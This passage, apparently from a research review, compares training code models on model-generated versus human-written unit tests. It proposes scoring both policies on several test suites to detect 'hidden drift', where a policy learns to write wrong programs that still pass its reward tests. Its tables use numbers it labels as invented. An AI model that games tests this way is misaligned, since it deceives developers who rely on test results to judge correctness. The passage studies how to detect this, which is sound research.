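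Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, without reinforcement learning, separately on solutions that had passed the generated tests and on solutions that had passed the human-written tests. On 186 Python tasks, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 2.1% to 5.9% with the generated tests and to 4.8% with the human-written tests. On 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, it rose from zero to 8.5% and 6.1%, respectively. The generated tests led by only two tasks on each benchmark, and extra data may explain the lead, because the generated tests covered a pool of 679 training tasks and the human-written tests covered 431.

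Generated tests reject correct programs too. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied tests that decide which programs to keep for fine-tuning. They asked junior programming experts to write further tests for 100 programs that had failed a model's tests, and 49% of those programs passed the new tests.

Agreement between the generated tests and the experts' tests was barely better than chance, at 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If this figure and the 49% refer to the same expert tests, only about 57% of the programs that passed the generated tests also passed the experts' tests. The generated tests were simple, and a model wrote them from the problem description alone. The experts judged most of the suites correct but incomplete. The experts' tests could also have had gaps, since the juniors saw the generated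 tests before writing their own.

Even these noisy verdicts were useful in training. Gureja and colleagues fine-tuned one model on programs that passed most of their generated tests and another on programs for the same problems that failed nearly all of them. The first model scored three points higher.

A program that passes generated tests but fails reference tests may still be correct. In Zhang's audit, only about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were wrong. Fan and colleagues used the official tests to measure ZeroCoder's selector drift, so the same doubt applies to their measurement.

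### Scoring both policies on both suites

To detect hidden drift, researchers could fix a set of problems in advance and sample programs from both policies at every checkpoint. They would then run every program on the generated tests, the reference tests and a set of independent tests. The generated tests have to stay the same across checkpoints. Otherwise the pass rate could fall only because the test writer had learned to write harder tests.

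Independent tests should come from a different source, because a random part of either suite would have the same gaps as the rest of it. People can also read the programs on which the suites disagree, which in *AuraForge* were only 179 of 2,450. They should check some of the other programs too, in case both suites are wrong in the same way.

Suppose the results look like this. All the numbers are invented.

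| Share of programs that | Both policies at the start | Generated arm at the end | Reference arm at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass the generated tests | 60% | 80% | 62% |
| pass the reference tests | 58% | 60% | 68% |
| are correct, according to the independent tests | 55% | 56% | 56% |

The two arms would look equal in a comparison that reported only final correctness, but both have drifted. The generated arm's reward has risen by 20 points, while the correctness of its programs has risen by only one. The reference arm has drifted less, with a ten-point rise in its pass rate on its own tests for the same one-point gain in correctness. Each policy has improved mainly on the tests used to train it, so running both policies on only one of the suites would reveal only one arm's drift.

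With 500 problems and one program for each, every figure in the table has a standard error of about two points. That is too large to distinguish final scores of 55% and 56%, but small enough to detect a drift as large as this 20-point rise.

In the generated arm, the difference between reward and correctness grew from 5 to 24 points, but these percentages don't show what went wrong. The difference equals false accepts minus false rejects, each as a share of all programs, so it can grow because false accepts rise or false rejects fall. The next table shows two breakdowns per 100 programs that give the same totals.

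| Result on the generated tests | Start, if no test is wrong | Start, if some tests are wrong | End, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass | 55 | 35 | 56 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 5 | 25 | 24 |
| Correct programs that fail | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong programs that fail | 40 | 20 | 20 |

If all the tests are correct, the policy has learned to write wrong programs that pass them. The tests accepted 11% of wrong programs at the start and 55% at the end, so J, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong programs, fell from 0.89 to 0.45. The reward now distinguishes correct programs from wrong ones much less well, and further training may do little good.

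If some tests are wrong, the policy has learned to satisfy them without making its correct programs any worse, and training has hardly changed the number of wrong programs that pass. For the second-largest-number problem, it might have learned to return 4 for the forbidden list `[4, 4]`. J has then risen from 0.08 to 0.45, so the reward distinguishes correct programs better. The totals are identical, so researchers need to record each program's result on each suite to know which of these has happened.

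### What the main comparisons published

None of the three main comparisons appears to include this full set of scores. For CURE's label-free run, the published comparison gives only the improvement after 150 steps, so it can't show whether reward and correctness had started to diverge.

Lee and colleagues published final scores for both of UTRL's arms, but the rise from 30 to 48 points in the generated-test arm has to be inferred from how often its tests caught the policy's mistakes. If nearly all correct programs passed, those tests accepted roughly a third of the wrong programs at first and more than half later.

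This counts as hidden drift, but it may be harmless, since the share of passing programs that were wrong fell slightly. A better policy also tends to make subtler mistakes, which any fixed set of tests catches less often. Running the reference arm's programs on the same generated tests would help tell these explanations apart. If they pass about as often, training on generated tests probably caused no extra drift.

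ZeroCoder reports final benchmark scores for runs rewarded with generated tests and runs rewarded with reference tests, but it measures selector drift across checkpoints only for the generated-test runs. The official tests also determine the reward in the reference-test runs, so they cannot show whether the model in those runs was learning to write bugs that they miss.
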